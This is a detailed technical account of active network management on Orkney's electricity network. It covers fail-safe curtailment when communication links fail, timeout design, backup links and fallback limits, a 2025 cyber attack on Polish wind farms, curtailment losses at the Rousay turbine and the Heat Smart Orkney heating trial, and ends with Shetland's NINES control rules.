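Sometimes a generator produces too much even though every link works. The local controller then opens the generator's breaker, confirms that the output is zero, waits, and closes the breaker again while holding the set point at zero. If the generator stays at zero, it becomes eligible for a higher set point after a further delay. If it starts producing power straight away, the local controller disconnects it again, and it stays off until an automatic or manual reset.

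By then, newer generators may be using the capacity that the tripped one freed. Suppose G1 tripped while producing 4 MW, G3 is now producing 2 MW and the flow is already at the trim level. Under Currie's rules, the scheme still gives G1 a set point of 2 MW, the amount that G3 is using. The flow rises above the trim level, and the scheme cuts G3's output by 2 MW under the ordinary trimming rule. The scheme limits how fast G1 may return so that G3 has time to respond.

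National Grid's distribution business adds a step before disconnection. Under Hood's standard, a panel at the customer's site first sends a set point. If the customer does not respond in time, the panel sends a "Stage 1" signal, which orders a reduction to a level agreed in advance. If that also fails, a "Stage 2" signal normally trips the generator. Typical deadlines are 10 or 30 seconds for each of the first two steps and 1 second for the trip. If the panel sends each signal as soon as the previous deadline passes, a generator that does not respond to the first two signals is off after 21 or 61 seconds.

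The wind farm in the 2006 Orkney trial took at least 65 seconds to reduce its output, so it would have missed a 30-second deadline every time, even though it was reducing output as instructed. Under these terms, the panel would have tripped it unless it responded faster to the Stage 1 signal.

Hood suggests sending the set point as a current of between 4 and 20 milliamps. A broken wire gives 0 milliamps, which the customer's equipment can distinguish from an instruction to stop. The Stage 1 and Stage 2 signals use normally open contacts, so a broken wire looks the same as no instruction at the customer's end. National Grid would find out about the break when the customer's confirmation signal failed to arrive.

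### A central controller that stops

If the central controller stops, all sites stop receiving its messages, and each local controller reduces its own generator to zero without relying on any central equipment.

Operators can produce the same result deliberately. Currie's central controller needs each generator's output, current set point and running status, and the scheme may not run properly if some of this information is missing. He therefore included a lockout that lets a control engineer reduce every ANM generator's output to zero. Switching the scheme off stops the ANM generators rather than letting them export freely. SSEN's status table for Orkney shows "ANM off" or "Zone off" when the control room has turned off all or part of the scheme.

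Restoring service can take longer than the fault lasted. If the DNO let one generator return every five minutes, as in Currie's example for a global trip, the last of Orkney's 15 generators would wait more than an hour, even if the cables had plenty of spare capacity.

Counting messages does not help if the central controller keeps running with faulty logic, because every site still receives a steady supply of set points, even though they are wrong. Hood requires each scheme to have at least one of three safeguards against failure: fail-safe curtailment that is ramped or delayed, separate overload protection, or a complete duplicate of the scheme. Of these, only the overload protection clearly covers faulty logic. A duplicate running the same software would make the same mistake, though it would help with a hardware fault. A diagram in Urquhart (2015), *Trial of Orkney Energy Storage Park*,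 suggests that the central panel on Orkney had two processors and two communications hubs by 2015.

Hood also limits how much a network can overload if the scheme does nothing. With every circuit in service and the scheme disabled, the load must not exceed 110 per cent of normal rating on an overhead line, or 125 per cent on other equipment. Orkney would not pass this test. In January 2013, its generators of all three classes totalled 65.94 MW. With 6 MW of local demand, full output would have put about 60 MW through cables rated at 40 MW, which is 150 per cent of their rating.

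National Grid wrote its limits years later, for its own networks and for schemes that curtail before a fault. Those limits would have allowed Orkney about 10 MW less generation than it had already connected. The Orkney scheme connects more generation to its cables partly because it relies more heavily on the fail-safe actions.

### A wrong switch position or network model

A control scheme can have accurate readings but apply them to the wrong network configuration. In the loop from the previous section, wind farms A and B are allowed to produce 12 MW between them when all lines are in service, but only 10 MW when B's line to the grid is open. If that line is open but its switch still signals "closed", the scheme permits 12 MW, all of which flows through A's line, rated at 10 MW.

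A meter on A's line would detect the overload, but the scheme would then cut B by too much. It would calculate that a cut at B reduces the flow on A's line by only a third of the cut, when it now reduces the flow by the full amount. To remove the 2 MW overload, it would cut B by 6 MW.

The opposite error is less serious. If the switch is closed but is indicated as open, the scheme limits the wind farms to 10 MW instead of 12 MW, and nothing overloads.

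Engineers can detect some of these errors by comparing a switch's reported position with the flow through it. If a switch is reported open but 5 MW is flowing through it, the report is wrong. Near-zero flow is weaker evidence that a switch is open, because a closed switch can also carry almost no power when production and demand balance. Currie proposed using both switch positions and measurements to work out which generators affect which constraint.

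If the reported network layout is one that nobody has prepared for, generators in Currie's ANM scheme may have to stay off, whereas under Hood's standard they move to preset outputs only after a delay. That delay must allow for the time operators need for planned switching. Otherwise, generators could shut down halfway through a routine change of layout.

An operator who expects the problem can avoid it by taking over and sending set points by hand. Hood requires that option at every site. Service resumes once the status is correct or an engineer has prepared rules for the new layout.

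None of this catches an error that doesn't show up in the readings. For example, if a cable's true rating were lower than the one in the database, the scheme would run normally while the cable overheated.

### How long to wait

A short timeout protects the cable, but it also means that energy is lost at every brief radio fault. When a measurement is missing, the time available depends on the last good reading and on how fast the flow can rise. In the mildest of Currie's scenarios, the worst combination of rising generation and falling demand increases the flow by 4.70 MW a minute.

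Hood's standard includes a "hold mode", which stops generators from increasing their output but doesn't make them reduce it. On Orkney, hold mode would remove the ANM generators' contribution to the rise in flow, leaving a worst-case rise of 3.95 MW a minute. The table shows how long the flow would take to reach the cables' combined rating of 40 MW.

| Last good reading (MW) | Time to reach 40 MW (seconds) | Time with ANM generators on hold (seconds) |
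|---|---|---|
| 37 | 38 | 46 |
| 35 | 64 | 76 |
| 30 | 128 | 152 |
| 20 | 255 | 304 |

If the last reading was 37 MW, roughly the trim level in that scenario, a 60-second timeout is too long for the worst case, even before adding the time the generators need to respond. If it was 20 MW, the same timeout is shorter than necessary. A designer could vary the timeout with the last reading, much as Currie proposed varying the operating margins.

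Hold mode gains only 8 seconds when the cables are nearly full, because the older generators and local demand cause most of the possible rise. It is more useful in National Grid's schemes, which already leave room for the next fault.

The energy lost because of a short timeout depends on how a link fails as well as how often. Hood requires the company's communication paths to be available 99.9 per cent of the time, which permits 8.76 hours of failure a year. Suppose a wind farm would otherwise produce a steady output, but stops as soon as contact drops and takes ten minutes to climb back. (In the 2006 trial, output rose by about 4 per cent of the rated value a minute, so ten minutes would bring a wind farm from zero to 40 per cent.) During the climb, the wind farm loses as much energy as it would normally produce in five minutes.

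If the link fails once a year for 8.76 hours, the wind farm loses just under 9 hours' output. If it fails 526 times for a minute each, the link is down for the same total time, but the wind farm loses six minutes' output per failure, or about 53 hours' output a year. A timeout of more than a minute would avoid all of these short stoppages.

A 60-second timeout may be quite acceptable for links to generators, since the central controller can still monitor the cable and curtail other generators. If the controller loses the link to the measurement, it can no longer monitor the cable. There is therefore little reason to give both kinds of link the same timeout, although Currie used 60 seconds as the example for both.

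### The reviews of Orkney

Smarter Grid Solutions, which supplied the equipment for the Orkney scheme, reviewed it in 2011 and found that communications problems were a significant cause of curtailment. Generators that exceeded their set points also contributed. KEMA reviewed the scheme in 2012 and also highlighted communications. It found that the real-time architecture, which is built to complete each cycle within a known time, was crucial.

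MacLeman summarised both reviews but gave no figure for the energy lost to either cause, so the summary does not show whether an owner on Orkney lost more to failed links or to full cables. Smarter Grid Solutions was assessing its own system, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate this problem, and a second consultancy identified the same one.

When a generator exceeds its set point, the local controller may cut its output to zero. Until then, the surplus takes up capacity on the cable, so the scheme may have to curtail another generator.

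SP Energy Networks' *Accelerating Renewable Connections (ARC)* (2017) describes a small ANM scheme that managed a wind turbine and a set of solar panels at Penmanshiel Farm in the Scottish Borders. The scheme reduced the turbine's output by 20 per cent when the voltage rose too high, but it reduced the generator's export to zero when the mobile data connection between the constraint monitor and the central computer dropped out. Both happened several times.

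The generator lost as much output in an hour without a mobile signal as in five hours of high voltage. The owner wanted to know why each cut happened, so the company built a website that showed the times, the durations and some of the readings. This let the owner tell a network problem from a communications problem, though it did not recover any energy.

### Backup links

The obvious remedy is a second link. If each link is down 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and they fail independently, both are down for about 53 minutes a year. But two radios that share a mast or a power supply can fail together. A better pair would combine different technologies, such as fibre and licensed radio, both of which Hood's standard allows.

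A generator also depends on links other than its own. A generator inside a local zone on Orkney needs a working link to its site, another to the local measurement unit and at least one to the cables. If three links are each available 99.9 per cent of the time, all three are working 99.7 per cent of the time, so even a scheme that meets Hood's requirement could leave such a generator without some essential data for 26 hours a year.

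UK Power Networks saw a risk that faulty communications would trigger fail-safe curtailment of customers in its Flexible Plug and Play trial. In slides published with MacLeman's, it proposed "resilient and redundant communications" as the remedy. It also stressed the need to settle where its responsibility ended and the customer's began. The slides date from the planning stage, so they do not show how much energy the redundant communications saved from curtailment.

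### Falling back to something other than zero

Better communication links make fail-safe actions less frequent. A DNO can also make each action less costly if it can find a generator output that is safe under all network conditions.

Some flexible connections in Australia have a fallback export limit above zero. In South Australia, SA Power Networks lets a household with solar panels export up to 10 kW when the local network has room. If the inverter loses contact, the limit falls to 1.5 kW, so a household exporting 5 kW would lose 70 per cent of its export instead of all of it. The network can accept this because the company has already allowed for 1.5 kW from each such home, which is also the fixed limit it has offered where the network is congested.

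Orkney's ANM generators have no equivalent allowance. The DNO could create one by reserving, say, 2 MW of cable capacity for generators out of contact, but the scheme would then have to start curtailing generators 2 MW earlier on every busy day, even when all the radios were working. A partial fallback looks more promising at Penmanshiel. If a cut of 20 per cent was enough to deal with the high voltage, falling back to 80 per cent might have been enough too. The DNO would first have to check this for the worst combination of voltage, demand and output.

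For a battery, zero may be the wrong fallback. Urquhart describes a trial in Kirkwall of a 2 MW battery that could charge when the cables were full. If it is charging at 2 MW and drops to zero because it has lost contact, the flow in the cables rises by 2 MW. It can't keep charging for long either, because at that rate its 500 kWh capacity fills in 15 minutes. The trial's requirements made the fallback a preset figure that operators could change, and the scheme used it when either the link or the quality of the battery's data deteriorated. If the battery failed to follow a critical instruction, the scheme disconnected it, as it would a generator.

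Local control is another way to avoid a complete stop. UK Power Networks designed its Constellation project around substation computers that could keep managing nearby generators after losing contact with the central system. A substation computer can read the flow through the substation's transformers and adjust the generators behind them, so managing those constraints requires a working link to each generator but not to the central system.

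How well this works depends on where the constraint is. If the only problem is high voltage at the wind farm's own connection, equipment at the site can measure it and respond on its own. But a local controller on an outer Orkney island has no measurements from the cables to the mainland. It could enforce a limit for its own line, but before letting a turbine run, it would still need either data from those cables or a cautious limit on the turbine's output.

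Staged reduction is useful even without a better fallback. Hood allows fail-safe curtailment to come on gradually or after a delay, so a short fault can clear before the generator has lost much output. This also avoids a sudden loss of many generators when a shared communications network fails, which Hood asks designers to consider as a risk to the national system. However, the constraint is unsupervised for longer, so the DNO needs either spare capacity or separate protection to cover that period.

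### When nobody can trust the messages

A cyber attack can cause any of these failures, or several at once. If it cuts a communication link, the fail-safe action works as designed. But an attacker can also send false readings or set points on schedule, and counting messages will not detect them.

On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms in Poland, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team. The farms lost communication with the distribution companies, which could no longer control them remotely, but kept generating. The transmission operator saw no effect on the stability of the power system. CERT Polska warned that the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation as well, but concluded that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the system at the time.

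CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes a further attack that day, which briefly shut down a steam turbine at a combined heat and power plant. The plant supplies heat to about 50,000 people, but customers lost neither heat nor electricity. Staff at first blamed a contractor who was doing maintenance, and investigators took more than three months to reconstruct what had happened.

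The attackers had reached the plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that a distribution company used to communicate with both sites. CERT Polska found that devices on the network could connect to one another. It recommends trusting such a network no more than the internet when its owner's security is unknown, even though a private network can seem a safe choice for a control scheme or its backup link.

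The Polish farms kept running after they lost contact, whereas generators with Orkney's fail-safe setting would have cut their output to zero. That setting is right for an overloaded cable, but it also lets an attacker who can only interrupt communications switch generators off. Letting generators run after they lose contact would prevent this, but it would leave the cable without a scheme to protect it.

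A partial fallback would limit the damage in both directions, where the network has room for one. Separate overload protection would also help if the attacker cannot reach it. CERT Polska found that the attackers in Poland had also disabled protection relays in two cases. Protection that shares a site network with the control equipment can fail in the same attack, even if it has its own meters and settings.

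Recovery is also slower after an attack than after a radio fault, when the scheme can resume as soon as the messages return. After an attack, engineers can't rely on the old set points, switch positions or software, and some of the equipment may no longer start. They have to repair or replace it and check its settings before they reconnect it, and an ANM generator with a fallback of zero stays fully curtailed until then.

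## What happened on Orkney from 2009 to 2026

The Orkney scheme took control of its first two generators in November 2009, more than five years after the Strathclyde study ended. *Policy, niches and diffusion in UK smart grid innovation* (Owaineh, Leach and colleagues, 2015) explains that British DNOs had little reason to hurry because regulation rewarded efficiency. In 2004 they spent only about 0.1 per cent of their revenue on research and demonstration. In 2005 the DNO applied to make Orkney a Registered Power Zone, a status that brought innovation funding from Ofgem, and a second Ofgem fund supported the work from 2006. Ofgem also helped the DNO and the generators to agree on the curtailment rules. MacLeman adds that nobody sold a ready-made ANM system at the time.

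### Growth, closure and a small reopening

In January 2013 the scheme had 15 generators with a total capacity of 18.54 MW. Most were small. Eight had a capacity of 900 kW each and three had 80 kW each, while the largest, the Hammars Hill wind farm, had 4.5 MW. SSEN had 23 ANM customers by 2018. SSEN's *Orkney Connection Options* (2023) puts the renewable capacity that the scheme allowed to connect at 21.8 MW, a little less than the 25 MW of the original capacity sum.

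In 2012, the DNO decided the scheme had reached its limit. It suspended new connections, except for single installations of up to 3.68 kW per phase, about the size of a household solar array. The few megawatts added after January 2013 presumably came from projects that already had agreements.

Small turbines had helped to fill the network. Installations below 50 kW connected outside the scheme, which could not curtail them, and MacLeman noted that they were gradually using up the network's capacity. The "last in, first off" rule did not protect the owners of ANM generators from this. If the cables are full and a farm turbine starts to produce 20 kW, the scheme has to curtail an ANM generator by about 20 kW, even if the farm turbine connected years later. Compton and Hull estimate in *Heat Smart Orkney (HSO) Project* that small-scale wind on the islands produces about 19 GWh a year, an average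 of 2.2 MW. Output is considerably higher in a strong wind, when the cables are most likely to be full. The DNO stopped accepting these installations in September 2012 and began looking for a way to bring them into the scheme.

In July 2020, after developing the ANM system further, SSEN released a limited amount of extra capacity, but did not say how many megawatts. The capacity available to an applicant depends on the location, the current export restrictions and the mix of generation. The mix matters because a tidal turbine, for example, can run in calm weather and use capacity that another wind farm would leave idle. Developers of larger projects can now ask to join the ANM scheme or apply for an ordinary connection, which has to wait for a new transmission link to the mainland.

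### Three good results and a 60 per cent loss

MacLeman published the results of three ANM generators without naming them. He used the production factor, which is a generator's annual output as a percentage of what it would produce if it ran at full power all year.

| Generator | Actual production factor after curtailment | Forecast for a low-wind year | Forecast for a high-wind year |
|---|---|---|---|
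| x | 35.5% | 35.2% | 42.1% |
| y | 44.1% | 35.5% | 36.6% |
| z | 41.2% | 38.9% | 43.8% |

Generator x only just reached the bottom of its forecast range, z was in the middle, and y exceeded its best forecast by 7.5 percentage points, or about 590 MWh a year for a 900 kW turbine.

The forecast for y is almost the same for a calm year as for a windy one, probably because the forecasts already allowed for curtailment and y's forecasters expected it to lose most of the extra output in a windy year. If so, y was curtailed much less than they expected. MacLeman did not explain why, or say which year the results came from, how windy it was, or where the three generators stood in the queue.

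A few years later, Koster and Hull described a much worse situation in *Leading from the Bleeding Edge*. Koster worked for the development trust that owns the turbine on the island of Rousay, and Hull for the charity Community Energy Scotland. They reported curtailment of up to 60 per cent in the outer zones. Individual sites were losing £150,000 to £350,000 a year, and community generators more than £1 million between them, enough to threaten their financial viability.

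MacLeman's three generators cannot have been losing 60 per cent at the time. The production factor after curtailment is

actual production factor = production factor without curtailment × (1 − share of output lost)

A turbine on a very good site might have a production factor of 45 per cent without curtailment. Losing 5 per cent of its output would reduce that to about 43 per cent, well within the range of MacLeman's results, while losing 60 per cent would reduce it to 18 per cent. Even generator x, the worst of the three, reached 35.5 per cent. To do that after losing 60 per cent of its output, it would have needed an uncurtailed production factor of 89 per cent, which is far higher than any wind farm achieves.

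Both accounts can still be true, because they may describe different generators in different years. Compton and Hull illustrate the effect of queue position with seven invented turbines in one zone:

| Position in the queue | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time under curtailment | 0% | 0% | 10% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% |

Curtailment averages 30 per cent, but the scheme seems to work almost perfectly for the first three turbines and to be ruinous for the owners of the last two.

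Curtailment also depends on location. A turbine in an outer zone may face a local limit as well as the limit of the mainland cables, and the 60 per cent figure refers to those outer zones.

MacLeman's results also date from the scheme's first few years. The Orkney Renewable Energy Forum's *Community Schemes* reports that the community turbines earned impressive returns in their early years, but that most were later heavily curtailed. Later ANM connections should not have caused the decline in returns, because they joined the queue behind the existing generators. Possible causes include small turbines outside the queue and a cable being out of service.

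Communications failures, rather than full cables, caused some of the early losses, according to the reviews of 2011 and 2012. Owaineh and colleagues identify the equipment as private lines leased from BT, which the project had expected to be the most reliable option. The lines failed repeatedly, and each failure triggered fail-safe curtailment.

### One turbine's losses in detail

The Rousay turbine is the best-documented case. The community trust for Rousay, Egilsay and Wyre, three islands with about 260 inhabitants, commissioned the 900 kW turbine in 2011. In the financial year 2016–17, the turbine lost 30 per cent of its production, about 700 MWh, to curtailment, which cost the trust about £110,000 in income.

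If the 30 per cent is a share of what the turbine could have produced, the turbine generated about 1,630 MWh out of a possible total of about 2,330 MWh. Its production factor was 21 per cent, about half that of generators y and z. Without curtailment the factor would still have been only 30 per cent, so poor wind or time out of service must also have reduced its output that year.

Rousay's loss works out at about £157 per megawatt-hour, which gives a rough check on Koster and Hull's figures. At that price, a loss of £350,000 is about 2,230 MWh, or 63 per cent of the potential output of a 900 kW turbine with a 45 per cent production factor. Five of the community turbines were ANM generators of this size. If they bore most of the £1 million loss, each lost around £200,000 a year, which is well within the range given for individual sites. The figures are consistent with one another, though they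 come from people campaigning for a remedy.

Compton and Hull put the Rousay turbine's curtailment at an average of about 80 MWh a year over four years, which seems to contradict the loss of 700 MWh in one of those years. The average appears to cover only marginal curtailment, when Rousay was the generator that the scheme was partly turning down, and to leave out the longer periods when the scheme had already stopped the turbine completely.

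### What £500,000 replaced

The scheme was cheap for the DNO. Owaineh and colleagues, relying on KEMA's 2012 review, put the cost of the ANM project at £500,000 and that of the alternative, another submarine cable to the mainland, at an estimated £30 million. The cable estimate looks realistic. According to SSEN's *Pentland Firth East Cable Replacement Successfully Completed*, SSEN spent £30 million replacing one of the two existing cables, although this was several years after the estimate.

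A ratio of 60 to 1 overstates the saving, because a third cable would have let generators export when the scheme curtails them and would have given the islands a spare route. The £500,000 also leaves out the income that generators lose to curtailment every year. Koster and Hull put this at about £3 million a year in Zone 1 alone, which contains Rousay and Eday. At that rate, the lost income would add up to the price of the cable in ten years, ignoring interest.

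The comparison differs between owners. If the 21.8 MW of ANM generators had shared the £30 million in proportion to their capacity, a 900 kW turbine would have paid about £1.24 million, equal to 11 years of curtailment losses at Rousay's 2016–17 rate. A turbine of that size losing £350,000 a year would have recovered its share in under four years, provided the cable ended its curtailment. One at the front of the queue would have paid the same amount and gained almost nothing.

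A new cable would not have prevented all of the losses either, because turbines in the outer zones would still have faced their local limits. In 2009 most of the 23 customers did not exist yet, so nobody could have collected such a contribution from them. The first two generators would have had to raise £30 million or wait. ANM let them start, and later owners could each decide whether the expected curtailment was tolerable, though some evidently underestimated it.

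### Exporting through a fault

During a network fault in 2018, SSEN kept its 23 ANM customers on Orkney exporting at a restricted level instead of switching them off as usual. The company said nobody in Great Britain had done this before.

The announcement did not say what had failed. It could plausibly have been one of the mainland cables, since SSEN (2019) mentioned two recent faults on the Pentland Firth East cable, both needing emergency repairs. But SSEN did not connect either fault with the 2018 event.

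It is also hard to tell how much the software did on its own. SSEN credited the ANM system with letting generation continue, but said the company had made the decision, which it called an example of "learning by doing". This suggests that staff chose to replace the usual shutdown with a lower limit, and that the software then held the generators to it. SSEN did not say who calculated the limit, how many megawatts it allowed or how long the fault lasted. It said it was exploring a similar function for its other ANM schemes.

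The principle is sound, though the details are missing. With one cable lost, the other can still export 20 MW. In moderate wind the firm generators do not need all of that capacity, so switching off every ANM generator wastes the rest. On a windy night with low demand, the firm generators would leave no capacity for the ANM generators.

A longer outage followed two years later. SSEN finished replacing the Pentland Firth East cable in November 2020, but the new cable developed a fault after a couple of months, according to Energy Voice. SSEN restricted exports from ANM generators and decided to bring the old cable back into use, although contractors had already removed about seven kilometres of the lines that had served it. The Orcadian's *Plans progress to repair electrical cable* reported that the company expected to finish by late February 2021. But SSEN energised the old cable on 30 March,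 after building 1.5 km of overhead line on the island of Hoy, and SSEN Distribution's *Pentland Firth East update* (2021) announced the end of the restrictions.

SSEN later decided to replace the failed cable instead of repairing it, because a repaired cable might fail again. None of these notices gives the amount of energy that the ANM generators lost. An owner can lose most of the winter's best generating weeks to a subsea cable fault, and cannot estimate that risk from wind records and a place in the queue.

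### Heating homes with curtailed wind

More than half of Orkney's households were in fuel poverty, meaning they spent over 10 per cent of their net income on fuel. Meanwhile, the scheme was stopping turbines in windy weather. The Heat Smart Orkney project tried to solve both problems by switching on electric heaters whenever the Rousay turbine faced curtailment. It ran from April 2016 to October 2018 and cost £1.6 million. The Scottish Government paid £1.2 million and the Rousay trust paid the rest.

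The project put storage heaters and hot water cylinders into 72 homes. A device at the turbine read the turbine's output and the signals from the ANM scheme, and passed them to software run by VCharge, a company later renamed Kaluza. The software calculated how much heating to switch on and sent commands to a controller in each home, all within a minute. Together the heaters could draw about 250 kW.

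The project did not have to change the ANM scheme, because extra heating in the zone lowers the flow at the constraint just as curtailing a wind farm does.

The queue could prevent a generator from benefiting when its owner switched on heaters. In the earlier example, the scheme has to remove 3 MW, and takes 2 MW from G3 (its entire output) and 1 MW from G2. If G3's owner switches on 0.25 MW of heating, the scheme needs to remove only 2.75 MW, but G2 gets the whole benefit and G3 stays at zero. The heaters help G3 only when it is the marginal generator, meaning that the scheme is cutting only part of its output. Rousay was in this position for only 2 to 4 per cent of the time in 2018 and 2019, and was fully curtailed for about three and a half times as long. The project therefore used the heaters only during marginal curtailment.

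Compton and Hull report the results:

| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal curtailment that remained (MWh) | 93 | 40 |
| Heating that the project switched on (MWh) | 20.5 | 6.6 |
| Share of that heating that coincided with marginal curtailment | 74% | 50% |
| Curtailment avoided (MWh) | 15 | 3.3 |
| Reduction in marginal curtailment | 15% | 8% |
| Extra income for the turbine | £2,300 | £510 |

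The total for two years is about 18 MWh, compared with 700 MWh lost in the year before the project. Technical faults explain part of the shortfall. In September 2019, when about half of the year's marginal curtailment occurred, a communications fault stopped the device at the turbine from passing on any information. Some heaters also ran when there was no curtailment. Much of this "zombie" load, which the team first suspected was faulty data, may have come from residents pressing the boost button for heat.

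Avoiding all of the marginal curtailment in 2018, about 100 MWh, would have been worth only roughly £15,000. The heaters were too small to absorb all of it, because the average cut was 366 kW. Curtailment was low in 2019 because other generators in the zone had shut down for maintenance and left more capacity for Rousay, which reduced the results further.

Residents liked the scheme. Only one household dropped out, and about a quarter reported lower fuel bills. Compton and Hull calculated that the project could cover its running costs with about five turbines and 800 heating devices. More turbines would help because the marginal turbine would more often be one in the project, so the heating would less often benefit an owner who had not paid for it. But the owners would have to agree on how to share the income, and the calculation does not include recovering the original £1.6 million.

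### Waiting for the transmission link

Orkney still depends on the distribution cables that made ANM necessary. SSEN Transmission is building a 220 kV link to Caithness, on the Scottish mainland, which would connect the islands to the national transmission grid for the first time. The project will cost more than £900 million and allow up to 220 MW of new renewable generation, according to the company's *Contracts awarded as Orkney-Caithness Link project gathers pace*.

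The link and the wind farms were held up for years because developers needed the link to export their electricity, while the case for the link depended on 135 MW of new generation. *Orkney Community Windfarms*, which covers the council's own projects on Hoy and Faray and at Quanterness, sets out this condition. Ofgem approved the case in 2023. By November 2024, work was under way on a new substation at Finstown, at the Orkney end of the link. SSEN Transmission's *Step forward in Orkney-Caithness 220kV Subsea Link* (2024) gave 2028 as the date for full operation.

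By July 2026, contractors had finished drilling the ducts that will bring the subsea cable ashore at both ends, but the cable had not yet been installed, as SSEN Transmission's *Major milestone reached on Orkney Link as drilling works completed at Dounreay* (2026) reported. At Finstown, the large civil works were nearly complete, and SSEN Transmission planned to start installing the main electrical equipment that summer, according to The Orcadian's *Orkney Link Project strides forwards*.

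The new link will not help the existing ANM generators until the local network can send power to it. SSEN Distribution plans a supply point at Finstown, which will become the main connection between the islands' distribution network and the transmission grid. It is one of three projects, costing about £55 million in total. Work on the three is due to start in spring 2027 and finish around 2030. Another will reinforce the supply to South Ronaldsay and nearby islands. SSEN warned in 2023 that the link would not remove every constraint on the distribution network, so some generators may still need ANM after it opens.

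The long wait has also affected projects that were never part of the ANM scheme. Low Carbon, the developer of two planned wind farms, Costa Head and Hesta Head, won government contracts in 2019 that guaranteed a price for their electricity. It then asked for more time to start building, blaming grid connection delays. In late November 2026, it emerged that Low Carbon had cancelled the contracts (Flett, 2026, *Agreements cancelled for two windfarm projects*). The economic case for both sites had changed significantly, but the company says it still intends to build them. Their planning permission runs out in April 2027 unless work begins. Grid delays were probably not the only reason for the cancellation, and Low Carbon has not explained it in detail.

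### What SSEN publishes and what is missing

SSEN's latest figure for the scheme's size is 21.8 MW, from May 2023. It does not show how much of the capacity released in 2020 has been taken up.

SSEN's public status page for the scheme shows the islands' demand as a proportion of the winter peak, and renewable output as a proportion of total capacity, leaving out installations below 50 kW. A table marks each zone amber when the scheme is curtailing a generator there and red when it has stopped one. Separate columns flag failures of SSEN's equipment and possible communications problems at generators' sites. The indicators are live, so they don't show owners how often a zone was red last winter.

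SSEN Distribution's *Orkney Active Network Management* (2023) provides a longer record of output, with data files for each year from 2016 to 2024. The most recent file, SSEN's *2024 - Half Hourly average Data for Orkney ANM* (2025), has 17,568 rows, one for every half-hour of the year. Each row gives the total output of the ANM generators, the total generation on Orkney and the total demand.

These figures cannot show how much energy the scheme curtailed. If the ANM generators produced 5 MW in a half-hour, the cause could be light wind or a cable at its limit. Telling the two apart would require the wind speed at each site, the condition of each turbine and the set points. The data also combine all the generators, so they don't show the differences between zones and queue positions that matter most to owners.

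Subtracting demand from generation gives a rough figure for the export through the mainland cables. But half-hour averages hide short overloads. If the flow is 45 MW for 5 minutes and 36.6 MW for the other 25, the average is 38 MW, which looks safe for cables that can carry 40 MW. The figure also leaves out the local limits inside Orkney.

SSEN does report some curtailment elsewhere. The quarterly report that SSEN (2025) released in October 2025 covers megawatt-hours lost because of outages, including outages on the transmission grid, but its listed contents do not include ordinary curtailment when every cable is working. Other companies publish more. SP Energy Networks' *Curtailment SPEN 009 Methodology* (2025) describes quarterly curtailment totals, which the company combines so that nobody can identify an individual customer. UK Power Networks updates its site-by-site record every day,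 and a separate team checked the timing and size of the events before the company first published the record.

SSEN's public data for Orkney do not show how often a flow exceeded its limit, how often the scheme cut the wrong generator or cut too much, or what proportion of the time the scheme was working. The scheme's long service and SSEN's decision to rely on it during a fault are evidence that the company finds it dependable, but they do not give an error rate. Part of this gap would be easy to fill with a dated log of the status page's indicators, which already distinguish curtailment, equipment failure, communications problems and a deliberate shutdown. The log would show how often each one occurred, although finding the wrong cuts would also require the measurements and set points behind the indicators.

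## Results from later schemes in Britain and abroad

Orkney's scheme mainly stops cables from overheating. The mainland grid keeps the islands' frequency steady, and other equipment handles most of the voltage problems. Later British schemes addressed different problems, beginning with one on a group of islands that had no cable to the mainland.

### Shetland's stability limits on wind

SSEN ran the NINES project (Northern Isles New Energy Solutions) on Shetland from 2010 to 2016. Demand there varied between 11 and 47 MW. Most of the supply came from diesel engines at Lerwick and gas turbines at the Sullom Voe oil terminal. The main wind farm, Burradale, had a firm connection and a capacity of only 3.68 MW, although it typically produced an exceptional 52 per cent of its theoretical maximum output.

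The obstacle to building more wind farms on Shetland was frequency, which falls when generation suddenly drops below demand. Losing a few wind farms barely changes the frequency of a large grid, but one short circuit on Shetland could disconnect all of its wind farms. The engines and turbines still running would then have to replace the lost power within seconds, while keeping the frequency within 1 Hz of the normal 50 Hz.

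*Increasing renewable penetration on islanded networks through Active Network Management* (Gill, Dolan and colleagues, 2015) describes the safe amount of wind as an "envelope" that changes with demand. Worst-case planning had limited wind capacity to the envelope's lowest point, about 4 MW, whereas ANM could allow more capacity by keeping output within the envelope hour by hour. In a simulation with flexible heating and a new power station at Lerwick, 16.1 MW of wind looked viable if owners would accept producing as little as 25 per cent of the theoretical maximum. Wind and tidal generators totalling 8.5 MW eventually connected under ANM, in addition to the 3.68 MW at Burradale.

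### A limit that moved with the output

The scheme calculated several limits on the ANM generators' combined output and applied the lowest. The *NINES ANM Operational Effectiveness Report*, by Kockar, Xu and colleagues, gives the original rules, which came from simulations at the University of Strathclyde. The margins started at 1 MW each.

| Purpose of the rule | Most that the ANM generators may produce (MW) |
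|---|---|
| Keep Sullom Voe's turbines available as backup | Zero if Sullom Voe is not exporting |
| Keep the frequency within bounds if all wind is lost | 14.3 − Burradale − margin |
| Let Sullom Voe replace the lost wind without exceeding 20 MW | 20 − Sullom Voe − Burradale − margin |
| Make Lerwick supply 40% of demand, to support the voltage in the south | 0.6 × demand − Sullom Voe − Burradale − margin |

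The frequency rule never restricted anybody. Even with Burradale at full output, it allowed 9.6 MW, more than the ANM generators' total capacity.

The Lerwick rule usually set the limit, but it worked badly because the limit rose with the ANM generators' own output. Suppose demand is 25 MW, Lerwick produces 12 MW and Burradale 2 MW. Sullom Voe and the ANM generators share the remaining 11 MW. If the ANM generators produce 3 MW, Sullom Voe produces 8 MW, and the rule gives a limit of 15 − 8 − 2 − 1 = 4 MW. The scheme therefore lets the ANM generators increase their output to 4 MW. Sullom Voe's fast controls respond by cutting its output to 7 MW, which raises the limit to 5 MW, and the process repeats until the ANM generators are no longer curtailed.

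If Lerwick produces 10.5 MW instead, Sullom Voe starts at 9.5 MW and the limit is 2.5 MW. The scheme cuts the ANM generators by 0.5 MW, Sullom Voe picks up the difference, and the limit falls by another 0.5 MW. This continues down to zero. The gap between the limit and the ANM output is always

Lerwick's output − 0.4 × demand − margin

The ANM output does not appear in this expression, so changing it cannot close the gap. Kockar and colleagues report the same "all or nothing" outcome from operating experience. The scheme could not correct the cause either, because it did not control Lerwick's engines.

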